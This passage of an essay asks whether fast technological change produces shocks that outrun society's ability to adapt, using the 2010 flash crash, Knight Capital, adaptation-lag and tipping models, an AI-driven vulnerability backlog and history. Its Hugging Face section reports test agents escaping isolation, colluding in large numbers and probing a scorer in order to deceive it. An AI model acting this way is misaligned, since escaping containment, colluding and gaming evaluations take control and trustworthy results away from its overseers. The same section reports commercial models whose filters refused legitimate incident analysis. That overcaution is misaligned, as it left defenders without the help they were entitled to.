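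The results also depend on what the researchers measured and how they extended the trend. Nuclear weapons, for example, were not clearly an improvement on earlier explosives when measured by cost-effectiveness. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that steepens faster than an exponential. Someone who expected acceleration would have been far less surprised by it.

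Some inventions also sped up later progress, which is acceleration in the strict sense. After a new superconducting material appeared in 1987, the highest temperature at which any material superconducts rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. The land speed record rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before the first jet-propelled car and by 164 a year after it. Neither of these sudden accelerations did society any obvious harm.

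A technology can shock people even when experts expect a jump in its performance, or when no jump occurs. The physicists who built the atomic bomb expected a huge gain in explosive power, but the people of Hiroshima had no warning. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress when AlexNet, the program that turned image recognition towards neural networks, won a competition in 2012, although it had only two earlier years of results for comparison. It also found no such jump in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. Smooth progress can still bring shocks, because a small gain can be enough to make a program useful.

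Economic forecasts are more direct evidence of what experts fail to foresee. Spaanderman describes a study of forecasts for 63 countries from 1989 to 1998. Forecasters predicted only two of the 60 recessions a year in advance. In October of the recession year, they still underestimated its severity in 50 of the 60 cases. Private forecasters and international organisations made very similar errors, so a government could not have protected itself by consulting more of them.

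Experts have misjudged steady technological trends as well as recessions. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, repeatedly underestimated how quickly countries would install solar and wind power. Its forecasters knew that both technologies were growing, so they were wrong only about timing. Predictions about AI have also shifted, as the AI Futures Project's repeated revisions showed.

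### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered most of the loss before the close. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, regulators traced the fall to an investor who used a computer program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures tied to the S&P 500 index of large companies. Every minute, the program sold an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price. Fast traders bought contracts and quickly resold them, which raised trading volume without adding lasting buyers, so the program sold more.

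Other traders spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheap futures and selling shares and index funds, including Spy, which tracks the same index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the futures fell 5% and Spy fell 6% within four and a half minutes. By then, offers to buy Spy had shrunk to about a quarter of their level that morning. The official account, CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), counts over 20,000 trades at prices more than 60% away from what they had been moments before. Some shares sold for a penny or less and others for as much as $100,000.

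The sale of 1,100 contracts pushed the futures price down by 12.75 points in about half a second. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard halted trading for five seconds. The pause gave buyers time to return, and the price then rose by more than 40 points, according to testimony from CME Group, which runs the futures exchange. The main share indices closed about 3% below the previous day.

Investors already knew about automatic selling, fast traders and index funds, so the surprise was how they interacted. Regulators took far longer to explain the crash than it had lasted. They published a preliminary report after twelve days, and the SEC (2010), which regulates American share trading, announced the joint findings almost five months after the crash. In 2015 American prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao with fraud and market manipulation. According to Encyclopedia.pub, he had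 placed thousands of E-mini orders just before the crash as part of a scheme to mislead other traders.

After the 2010 crash, regulators extended automatic trading pauses to individual shares to guard against a repeat. The new rules failed to protect investors on 24 August 2015, when trouble appeared in a different part of the market and the prices of many exchange-traded funds diverged from their underlying value.

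### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, lost more than $460 million in one morning. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a small mistake. A technician installing new software missed one of eight servers, which still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that detected when the old program's orders were complete, and had not tested the program again. The new software used the same on-switch as the old program, so turning it on also started the old program on the missed server, which kept sending orders after they had been filled.

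When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server. The old program started and kept sending orders because it received no signal that it had already bought or sold enough. In 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

From about 8 a.m., Knight's computers sent staff 97 e-mails naming the old program, but nobody acted on this warning before the market opened at 9:30. Once the trouble began, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked properly, and those servers started sending faulty orders too. Knight had put a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it had never connected the limit to the system that placed the orders.

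A clerk making the same mistake by hand, at one trade a second, would have made 2,700 trades in 45 minutes and lost about $300,000 at the same average loss per trade. The machine's speed turned a minor error into a threat to the firm's survival. This example is about fast machines, though, and it supports the argument about accelerating progress only to the extent that faster progress puts more such machines into use before their owners have learned to control them.

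No automatic safeguard stopped the orders, so they continued until Knight's staff halted them. Investors then saved Knight from bankruptcy, and it later merged with another trading firm, Getco, as Finextra reported. The losses did not spread through the financial system, although prices moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks where Knight accounted for over half of the trading. The SEC fined Knight $12 million and ordered an independent review of its software and risk controls.

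Regulators already knew of the danger, and in November 2010 the SEC had adopted a rule requiring brokers to guard against such errors. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market. It fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could also send mistaken orders. The SEC concluded that a second technician could have prevented the later disaster by checking the installation.

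### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. No person had told them to attack another company, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them during the test.

The intrusion at Hugging Face began on Saturday 11 July. Five days later, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but it did not know whose. OpenAI received an alert about its own agents on 19 July and connected them to the break-in the next day. It announced this on 21 July, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes, so public attribution took ten days from the start of the intrusion.

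Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting, but the details still surprised Ajeya Cotra, who helped write METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things she got wrong at first. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. She had expected a few escaped agents, or perhaps a group that OpenAI had set up to work together. Most of the agents were looking for information about the automatic scorer so that they could deceive it, whereas she had assumed they wanted the answers to their test.

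The agents' behaviour came from several things that OpenAI already knew about separately: models sometimes cheat on tests, they can work in teams, and they may keep trying when a task seems impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many agents already had the right answer but kept going because they expected the scorer to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

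There were warnings here too. In late May, more than six weeks before the attack, a team at OpenAI saw agents communicating without permission and using the internet. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and testing resumed a few days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI also had a monitoring system but did not switch it on for these tests. It later estimated that the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

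Hugging Face contained the damage by closing the security flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing stolen credentials. The intruders had reached a limited set of internal data, but the company found no sign that they had altered the public models or data on its site. AI flagged the attack and then analysed a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, which would usually have taken days. But the commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused to process the log, because their safety filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company had to use a model that it could run on its own computers. Both the filters and the investigation were ordinary, but nobody had planned for the filters to block the investigation.

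OpenAI stopped the tests, temporarily paused some training, and locked away the model mainly responsible. It now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more powerful models with access to tools. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Hugging Face changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

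Cotra thinks the incident went more than halfway from earlier cases of AI cheating to an AI takeover, and she doubts that there will be another warning in time. That is a personal impression, and "halfway" is hard to define. Her mistaken expectations are stronger evidence that shocks are hard to foresee, because she is a specialist and still misjudged the size and purpose of an attack that newspapers had been reporting for weeks. Forecasting the next one in detail would be harder still. Unlike the failures of 2010 and 2012, this one also involved rapid progress, because OpenAI had begun training the new models only in May and June, and by July their abilities had outgrown its precautions.

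### Does unpredictable mean unstable?

Being unable to predict an event's details doesn't mean it will end badly. Physicists can predict the pressure in a tyre without being able to predict the path of any single gas molecule. On the morning of 6 May 2010 nobody could have said which shares would sell for a penny that afternoon, yet the market as a whole recovered because buyers returned when prices fell. Whether a shock causes lasting trouble depends on whether something pushes the system back towards normal soon enough.

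People can also foresee a shock and still be unprepared for it, as in von Neumann's example of atomic defence. Regulators had described the danger that ruined Knight, and security specialists had forecast attacks by autonomous AI. In both cases people inside the company received warnings and failed to act on them. Better forecasting would have helped less than a reliable way to get the warnings to a person or system that could stop the machines.

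Nobody can tell from three well-known failures whether shocks become more common as progress speeds up, because people remember spectacular failures and don't count the new systems that caused no trouble. The study by AI Impacts doesn't show this either, since it measured jumps in technology rather than the harm that followed. The case for a link rests mainly on the mechanisms. The one about learning time is probably the strongest, because it applies even to a technology that progresses smoothly.

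If the details of a shock are unpredictable, the natural response is to prepare for symptoms instead of causes. The futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds without needing to know why prices were falling. A limit on Knight's total position would also have worked, whatever had gone wrong with its software. Sandberg cautions that such a safeguard stops only the events its designers described in advance and may give a false sense of security about the rest. A safeguard that measures prices can miss a slow change in how traders depend on one another, and one that is too sensitive will keep interrupting normal business until someone switches it off. The designers need to know which symptom to look for, and each new technology may produce a different one.

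## When does change outrun a society's capacity to adapt?

In 2010 the futures exchange could halt trading within seconds because people had written the rule in advance. When a technology brings a problem that no rule covers, people have to work out a response while the technology keeps changing. Their lag behind it may level off at a tolerable size, or grow until something breaks. Simple mathematical models help distinguish these outcomes, but nobody has fitted them to a whole society, so their numbers are only illustrative.

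### A society that follows at a distance

Let x be the level of technology, and y the level to which a society has adapted its skills, rules and defences. Suppose the society keeps closing the gap at a speed that depends on a delay τ (tau):

y′ = (x − y)/τ

Here y′ is the rate at which adaptation improves. If technology stood still, the society would close about 63% of the gap in τ years and 63% of what remained in the next τ years. This model is a simplified version of Ogburn's cultural lag, and Mueller's objection also applies to it, because technology and adaptation have no common scale.

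If technology grows exponentially at rate g, adaptation ends up growing at the same rate but stays at a fixed fraction of technology. Call the fraction k. Putting y = kx into the equation gives kg = (1 − k)/τ, so

y/x = k = 1/(1 + gτ)

The growth rate g is about 0.69 divided by the doubling time. The table uses a five-year delay and compares a slow technology with AI at two doubling times that researchers have reported.

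| Technology doubles every | Adaptation as a share of technology | Distance behind, in doublings | Distance behind, in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.74 | 0.4 | 4.3 years |
| 7 months | 0.14 | 2.8 | 1.6 years |
| 4 months | 0.09 | 3.5 | 1.2 years |

The society whose technology grows fastest is the least far behind in time. It has adapted to the technology of fourteen months ago, but that technology was less than a tenth as powerful as today's. The model also rests on the generous assumption that a society with a gap ten times as large will pass laws and train people ten times as fast, whereas a real parliament has a limited number of sitting days. If adaptation has a top speed, exponential growth will eventually exceed it, and the share in the table will fall towards zero.

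The share stays constant when technology grows at a steady rate, however fast, but falls when growth accelerates. If technology's doubling time suddenly fell from ten years to four months, the share would drop from 0.74 to about 0.15 within a year. If technology then went back to doubling every ten years, the share would recover much more slowly, reaching only 0.59 after five years.

But the society in this model never collapses. It always follows technological change with a larger or smaller lag, like the towns in Ogburn's example of the car.

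### When lag turns into collapse

A model can produce collapse only if it includes a limit on how far behind a society can safely fall. Suppose a growing city takes five years to provide new school places and can cope with 2,000 children who have none. If 300 more children arrive each year, the shortage settles at 1,500. If 500 arrive each year, the shortage passes the limit on its way to 2,500. Under exponential growth, the gap between technology and adaptation stays a constant share of the technology level but keeps widening in absolute terms, so it would eventually pass any fixed limit. The risk of collapse therefore depends largely on whether the gap a society can bear grows with its technology. It may well grow to some extent, since richer countries can usually afford more spare capacity.

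Climate scientists and ecologists study a more dramatic version of this problem. In rate-induced tipping, a system collapses because conditions changed too fast, although it could have survived the same change made slowly. A waiter can carry a full bowl of soup to any table in a restaurant, but not at a run. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, separated this mechanism from two others, in which conditions pass a critical level or random disturbances push the system over the edge. One of their examples is the equation

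x′ = (x + λ)² − μ

In this equation, x is the condition of the system rather than the level of technology, λ (lambda) stands for outside conditions, and μ (mu) is a positive number that sets how strongly the system returns to safety. If λ stays fixed, the system has a safe resting point at x = −λ − √μ. If a disturbance pushes x above −λ + √μ, x grows towards infinity, which represents collapse. The safe point exists for every value of λ, so no level of outside conditions is dangerous in itself.

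Now let λ rise at a steady rate ρ (rho), and write u for x + λ. Then

u′ = u² − μ + ρ

If ρ is below μ, the system can follow the moving safe point at u = −√(μ − ρ), and the threshold for collapse lies at u = +√(μ − ρ). As ρ increases, these two points move closer together until they meet at ρ = μ. If ρ is larger than μ, u′ is positive for every u, so the system has no equilibrium and must eventually run away.

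Faster change makes a society more vulnerable to shocks even below this critical rate. With μ = 1, the distance between the safe point and the threshold is 2 when nothing is changing, 1.4 at half the critical rate and 0.6 at nine tenths of it. A sudden shock of size 1 would push the system past the threshold only in the third case. A society near its limit could therefore seem to be coping until it met a shock that it would have absorbed when change was slower.

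A system can survive a short burst of change above the critical rate. At 10% above that rate, a system that starts from its usual resting point has about sixteen times its normal recovery time before halting the change would no longer save it. At twice the critical rate, it has only about three times. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) examines such points of no return in models where a dangerous level and a dangerous speed can act together.

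The difference between safe and dangerous speeds can be small. In a simple climate model that Ashwin and colleagues tested, the planet recovered from a change when the parameter controlling its speed was 0.18 per year, but not when it was 0.19. They also warned that the usual statistical signs of approaching collapse may not work for rate-induced tipping, because those signs appear when a safe state is losing its stability. In rate-induced tipping, the safe state remains stable but moves too fast for the system to keep up.

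### Do societies behave like this?

Ashwin and colleagues suggested economics and the social sciences as possible fields for their theory but did not model a society. *Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems* (Vasconcelos, Marquitti and colleagues, 2023) goes further by combining a threshold for collapse with the lag equation. In this model, a system gradually adjusts to new conditions and suffers from the remaining mismatch. It can survive indefinitely if the mismatch stays below 1 on the model's scale. Under steady change, the mismatch equals the speed of change multiplied by the delay, so a society with a five-year delay could bear up to 0.2 units of change a year.

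The equations imply that a total change of less than one unit is safe at any speed if the system starts in good condition, so speed is dangerous only when the change is also large. They also imply that most of the damage appears only as the speed nears its critical value. The system's condition is still 87% of normal at half the critical speed but only 44% at nine tenths of it, so good results so far are little help in judging how close the limit is.

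Vasconcelos and colleagues also simulated 30 networks of 1,000 systems that help each other adapt. The systems with few connections collapsed first. Without their help, even the best-connected systems then lost their capacity to adapt and collapsed too. A country might similarly depend on small colleges that retrain workers for its large employers. The result depends on assuming that connections only help, and the researchers acknowledge that connections can also spread shocks.

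They suggest that rate-induced collapse could occur when cities grow faster than their water pipes, when automation advances faster than people learn new skills, and when AI develops faster than regulation. These problems are real and the explanation is plausible, but nobody has estimated the critical speed for any of them. They write that AI development is faster than regulation "by many orders of magnitude" but give no measurement. They also admit that data on such collapses are scarce and that researchers lack general statistical methods for distinguishing rate-induced collapse from other explanations.

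The physicist Claudius Gros estimated how quickly opinion can shift before democratic politics becomes unstable in *Entrenched time delays versus accelerating opinion dynamics* (2017). He modelled institutions that respond to what voters wanted some years earlier. If voters change their minds quickly, the response arrives when they already want something else. Their reaction then produces another late correction, and politics starts to swing back and forth. By his estimate, the swings become permanent if opinion shifts in less than about seven months where the average delay is one year, or in less than about fifteen months where it is four years. Close to that threshold, a political system may need decades to settle after a crisis.

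These thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that delays are mixed and recent demands count most. If every response took exactly four years, Gros's figures would put the threshold at about 32 months instead of 15. Gros notes that his model describes swings within a democracy rather than its fall. Such swings would be disruption rather than destabilisation. He also notes that testing the theory would need far more data.

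The model also concerns the speed of opinion, which need not follow the speed of technology. *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts* (2019) found that songs were rising and falling faster in the charts. It raised the possibility that politics was speeding up as well, though people can tire of a song much sooner than they change their vote.

### Control, goals and identity

A society can also fall behind in different ways at once, so a single delay cannot describe how far behind it is. Sandberg distinguishes gaps in control from gaps in judgement. A gap in control, or cybernetic gap, opens when a process runs faster than whatever is supposed to control it. If a rebellious province needs two months to raise an army and the emperor's troops need three to arrive, the emperor will probably lose the province, however large his army. He could station troops there under a local governor,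 but the governor might then rebel. The gap depends on relative speed, so it stays the same if control speeds up as much as the process does.

An ethical gap opens when machines act faster than people can decide what the machines ought to do. Sandberg's example is nuclear missiles, which take about 30 minutes between Moscow and Washington but only about five between Islamabad and Delhi. Leaders with 30 minutes can telephone each other, but in five they have almost no time to find out whether a launch was an accident. A computer could order a reply within five minutes, which would close the cybernetic gap but leave people no time to judge whether to retaliate. Automating government could have a milder version of this effect. Routine decisions would become faster, but officials might come to prefer rules that a computer can apply, and citizens might be unable to find out how it had decided.

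Governments normally work in layers that change at different speeds. A constitution outlasts many laws, and a law outlasts many policies and fashions. The slow layers can steady the faster ones as long as people in each layer understand what is happening in the next. Sandberg suggests that before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators did not understand what new financial products would do. Such a lack of understanding can lead to a policy vacuum, in which people have to act without a policy to guide them.

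Sandberg's third idea is a "change budget", the amount of change that a person or organisation can absorb without losing its identity. A university that replaces all its professors over forty years is still the same university, but if it replaces them in one summer, it is arguably a new one with the old name. Preserving identity is different from keeping order, because a society might adapt quickly enough to stay stable and still lose what its members valued about it. An institution that remakes itself to keep up with change also uses up its budget sooner. But the budget has no unit, and people disagree about which features an institution must keep to remain the same.

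### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the discoveries and events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. In their version, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and engineers test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts walk on the Moon in 1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took part in the real negotiations and later wrote that he and the others would probably have taken a much riskier course if they had needed to decide within 24 hours.

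If everything, including thought, became ten times as fast, history would take the same course in less time. The danger comes from uneven acceleration. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a second version of the scenario, in which technology takes a full century to develop but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, so they have a tenth of the usual time to understand each invention and agree on what to do about it. In the lag model, if a technology went from doubling every ten years to doubling every year while the delay in adapting stayed at five years, adaptation would fall from 74% of the level of technology to 22%.

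Faster research would shorten the time between one new weapon and the next, so a government might have to handle a second crisis before it had learned anything from the first. The crises themselves would not necessarily be shorter, because ships and diplomats might still need days to cross the Atlantic. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than drug development, which needs slow experiments. A society could then face new cyberweapons years before it had the medicines that the same AI had helped to design. They argue that human decisions would struggle to keep pace with faster progress, but do not claim that such progress would be worse overall.

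### A queue of software flaws

Software repair offers a rare chance to measure both the speed of change and the speed of adaptation. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own. The scheme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair important programs before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, which publish their code and often rely on volunteers to maintain it.

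By May, according to Anthropic, the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in those projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% of these as real and 62.4% as high or critical.

Each flaw then has to wait for people at several steps, which Shivam lists in *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000+ vulnerabilities, flags security bottleneck*: reproducing the flaw, judging its severity, agreeing with the maintainers on when to disclose it, designing and testing a patch, and distributing it. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes a study by the security firm Tuskira, which found that Anthropic had reported 1,596 verified flaws over about nine weeks. That is roughly 25 a day, against about 1.5 visible repairs a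 day. Maintainers typically acknowledged a report within about five hours, so they were not ignoring the problem. But the backlog had reached about 1,500, which would take more than two and a half years to clear at the current rate of repair, even if no new reports came in.

A snapshot after nine weeks overstates the problem. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*, so maintainers could not have finished with the newest reports. If maintainers are keeping up, repairs catch up with new reports after such a delay. Later figures in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) show no sign of this in the public count.

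| | Spring 2026 | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers or listed publicly | 1,596 | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 97 | 202 | 217 |

Only 15 more flaws had been marked "fixed" in about two months, or one every four days. Most of the AI's 37,966 findings had not yet reached the public list, so dividing the 217 fixes by that total, which gives 0.6%, would be a misleading measure of how much people repair. People had fixed about 3% of the listed flaws, a figure that is low partly because so many entries were new.

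The count also misses repairs because, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, it covers only what Anthropic itself reports to open-source projects. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own software and quietly patches it, the count leaves it out. Some companies have clearly increased their capacity. Techzine notes that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an older AI model had helped it find two versions earlier. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The overload seems to be worst where a few maintainers, many of them unpaid, receive reports from outside. Some of them asked Anthropic to slow down.

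More reports can even mean fewer repairs. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Across all projects, Anthropic's list included 1,654 duplicates. Suppose a maintainer works 40 hours a week, half the reports she receives describe real flaws, and she needs one hour to check each report and eight to repair each real flaw. With ten reports a week, she has 30 hours left and can repair three or four flaws. With 30 reports, she has ten hours left and can repair one. With 40, she can repair none. She could stop reading reports, but then she would miss the serious ones. A queue like this can break down because repair capacity falls as demand rises.

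After a maintainer releases a patch, businesses still have to install it. Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between a private report of a flaw and a working repair inside a large company. Testing alone commonly takes two to six weeks, because a patch can break other software. A single flaw in the image program ImageMagick can also spread to eighteen or more packages that include its code. Attackers can exploit a flaw before companies finish installing the patch, since its details may already be public.

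Despite the backlog, nothing had visibly collapsed by November 2026. VulnCheck counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and knew of attackers exploiting two of them. Attackers may have exploited others unnoticed, and the flaws existed before the AI found them. The backlog becomes much more dangerous if attackers obtain an equally capable model before maintainers clear it. More reports are likely, since Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join the project.

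### Which delays can be measured?

The software case shows that a society has no single, fixed capacity to adapt. Mozilla could assign its engineers to hundreds of repairs, while a volunteer may have only her evenings. Capacity can grow with money, practice and urgency, but it can also shrink under pressure. AI can help people adapt as well as force them to. Anyone who says that technology will outrun society therefore needs to specify which institution will fall behind and by how long.

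The lag model can accommodate much of this objection, because its result depends only on the growth rate multiplied by the delay. If technology doubles every four months, an institution with a four-month delay stays at 59% of technology's level, compared with 9% for one with a five-year delay. To stay at the original 74%, an institution with a five-year delay would have to cut that delay to two months.

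Lawmaking is fairly easy to time. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force 39 months later, in August 2024. If the length of tasks that AI can complete had doubled every seven months, it would have grown nearly fiftyfold in that time, or more than 800-fold with a doubling time of four months. The proposal came before ChatGPT, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models while still debating it.

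How quickly a law goes out of date depends partly on how it is written. A rule that makes companies pay for the harm they cause can outlast many generations of software, whereas a list of regulated techniques may soon be out of date. Parliaments can also pass laws quickly. The British government introduced its Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. But members had little time to examine it, and they acted so quickly because most of them agreed that there was an emergency. Such agreement may be harder to reach on AI while experts still dispute whether its progress is accelerating.

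Vaccines have clearer starting and finishing dates. Regulators first authorised a fully tested Covid-19 vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The previous record, set by the mumps vaccine in the 1960s, was about four years. Manufacture and delivery took longer, and most people in low-income countries were still unvaccinated a year after the first authorisation. Some of the delay was administrative. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a key American meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator must give at least fifteen days' public notice. Officials could shorten the notice period before the next emergency, but it would be much harder to shorten the time a factory needs to grow cells or a trial needs to reveal side effects.

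Retraining time is harder to measure because workers may finish a course long before they have adapted. A nursing degree in Britain usually takes three years, but a former call-centre worker has adapted only when she has found a nursing job and can live on the pay. The delay also includes the time she took to realise that her old job would not come back. If AI changes which skills employers want every year or two, she may have to choose a three-year course before anyone knows whether the job will still exist when she finishes.

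## Has rapid change destabilised societies before?

Nobody has measured how fast change would have to be to break down a real society, but many countries have changed quickly, and scholars have argued about the results since the 1960s. At that time, the US government gave aid to poor countries partly because it believed prosperity would keep them peaceful. Two American scholars warned that rapid change could make them less peaceful.

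### Lost rank and unmet demands

In *Rapid Economic Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (1963), the economist Mancur Olson argued that fast growth unsettles the people who gain from it as well as those who lose. A merchant who has just become rich may find that the old landowning families still hold every public office. A craftsman whose trade has vanished has lost his standing along with his income. Both have reasons to want a different political order, and growth also draws them into cities, where agitators can reach more people with less effort.

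Olson added that growth can leave most people poorer. Suppose five households earn 10 each, and growth raises one household's income to 40 while the other four fall to 9. Average income rises from 10 to 15.2, but the typical household is worse off. The American Interest's *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (2006) describes two other ways this can happen. A country that invests heavily has less left to consume, and prices often rise faster than wages during a boom. A country new to industry also has few institutions to support the unemployed.

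Olson's examples included Russia under the last tsar, Cuba before Castro, and Czechoslovakia. The Czechoslovak example was plainly bad evidence, because he cited a rise in the Communist vote after the war, when the Communists controlled the elections. He also chose countries where trouble had followed growth, so his examples can't show how often growth occurs without trouble. The American Interest defends the study of exceptions by pointing to the Comet, the first passenger jet. Most of its flights landed safely, but the few crashes mattered more than the average. That is a good reason to examine the crashes, but working out how dangerous the aircraft was also requires counting the safe flights.

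The political scientist Samuel Huntington (1968), in *Political Order in Changing Societies*, put the emphasis on institutions. Schools, newspapers and city life lead people to expect more and to demand it from their government. If parties, courts and parliaments develop too slowly to handle those demands, people turn to riots and coups. Huntington summarised this as three ratios:

- social frustration = social mobilisation ÷ economic development
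- political participation = social frustration ÷ opportunities to get ahead
- political instability = political participation ÷ strength of political institutions

Social mobilisation here means the spread of schooling, literacy, cities and mass media. The ratios are only shorthand for an argument, but substituting each one into the next shows something that is easy to miss:

instability = mobilisation ÷ (development × opportunities × institutions)

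Economic development is the denominator in Huntington's ratio, so in his theory growth calms a country unless it raises people's demands even faster. Huntington therefore saw growth as less destabilising than Olson did, even though he borrowed many of Olson's mechanisms.

His best evidence on speed came from a comparison of 67 countries. It combined the rates of change in six indicators of modernisation, such as schooling and the number of radios, between 1935 and 1962. The correlation between this combined rate and political instability from 1955 to 1961 was 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Countries with a large share of children in primary school had few revolutions, but countries where primary enrolment was rising quickly were less stable.

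Many of the countries that changed quickly were also poor or newly independent, and their people had hardly had time to accept their borders and constitutions. Any of these conditions could have caused both the rapid spread of schools and the instability. Huntington himself noted that late modernisers had to build a state, unite a nation and develop an economy all at once, whereas Europe and North America had usually faced these tasks one at a time. By one historian's dating, England took 183 years to consolidate a modernising leadership, while 21 countries that began in the early twentieth century took an average of 29 years.

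### Booms and slumps

Faster economic growth, by contrast, went with less political violence in a comparison of 53 countries that Huntington reproduced. It set their growth in income per head against deaths from domestic political violence between 1950 and 1962. Five of the six countries growing by less than 1% a year had ten or more deaths per million people, while none of the seven growing by at least 6% did. Part of this pattern arises because richer countries were both less violent and faster-growing at the time. Among 34 poorer countries, growth and violence were almost uncorrelated.

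Huntington also noted that revolutions often follow a long period of growth that ends in a sharp downturn, as in France in 1788 and 1789. People plan their lives around rising incomes, which then fall. In Latin America, coups were more frequent in years when the economy worsened.

War can damage an economy, so simply comparing growth with conflict might mistake an effect of war for its cause. To avoid this, Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti used changes in rainfall to isolate growth shocks that war could not have produced. Their study of 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999, *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2004), found that a fall in growth of five percentage points raised the chance of civil conflict the next year by about half. Antonio Ciccone later objected that the result depends on using year-to-year changes in rainfall instead of rainfall levels.

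Some economic slumps have also changed how people vote in rich democracies. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch examined more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies in *Going to Extremes* (2016). After financial crises, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% on average, so a party with 10% would typically have risen to about 13%. Ordinary recessions had no comparable effect.

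Tests have given Huntington's theory modest support. Kelley found that the theory's measures of change were only weakly associated with instability. In the less developed European societies, however, a wider gap between social mobilisation and economic growth was associated with more instability after she controlled for repression and the strength of institutions. Repression complicates all such tests because people who are afraid to protest can appear content.

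These results show that the direction of change matters, but they don't show that speed is harmless, because a slump is itself a rapid change. People adjust more easily to a sudden rise in income than to a sudden fall. A technology can cause both at once if it makes a country richer but ruins a particular trade. National growth figures would then show a boom while thousands of people were living through a slump.

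In a 2006 foreword to Huntington's book, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama cited Iran in 1978 as the most notable later case of a society modernising faster than its institutions developed. He also observed much more disorder between 1945 and 1968 than in the following four decades, which suggests that Huntington had partly described a phase that new states pass through. The collapse of the Soviet Union also fit Huntington's theory poorly, because he had ranked Soviet institutions among the strongest in the world.

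### Wages in industrialising Britain

Britain's industrial revolution is the usual example of technology that enriched a country long before it enriched the workers. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named this delay after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. According to the figures Allen used, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%, and did not rise at all between 1800 and 1830.

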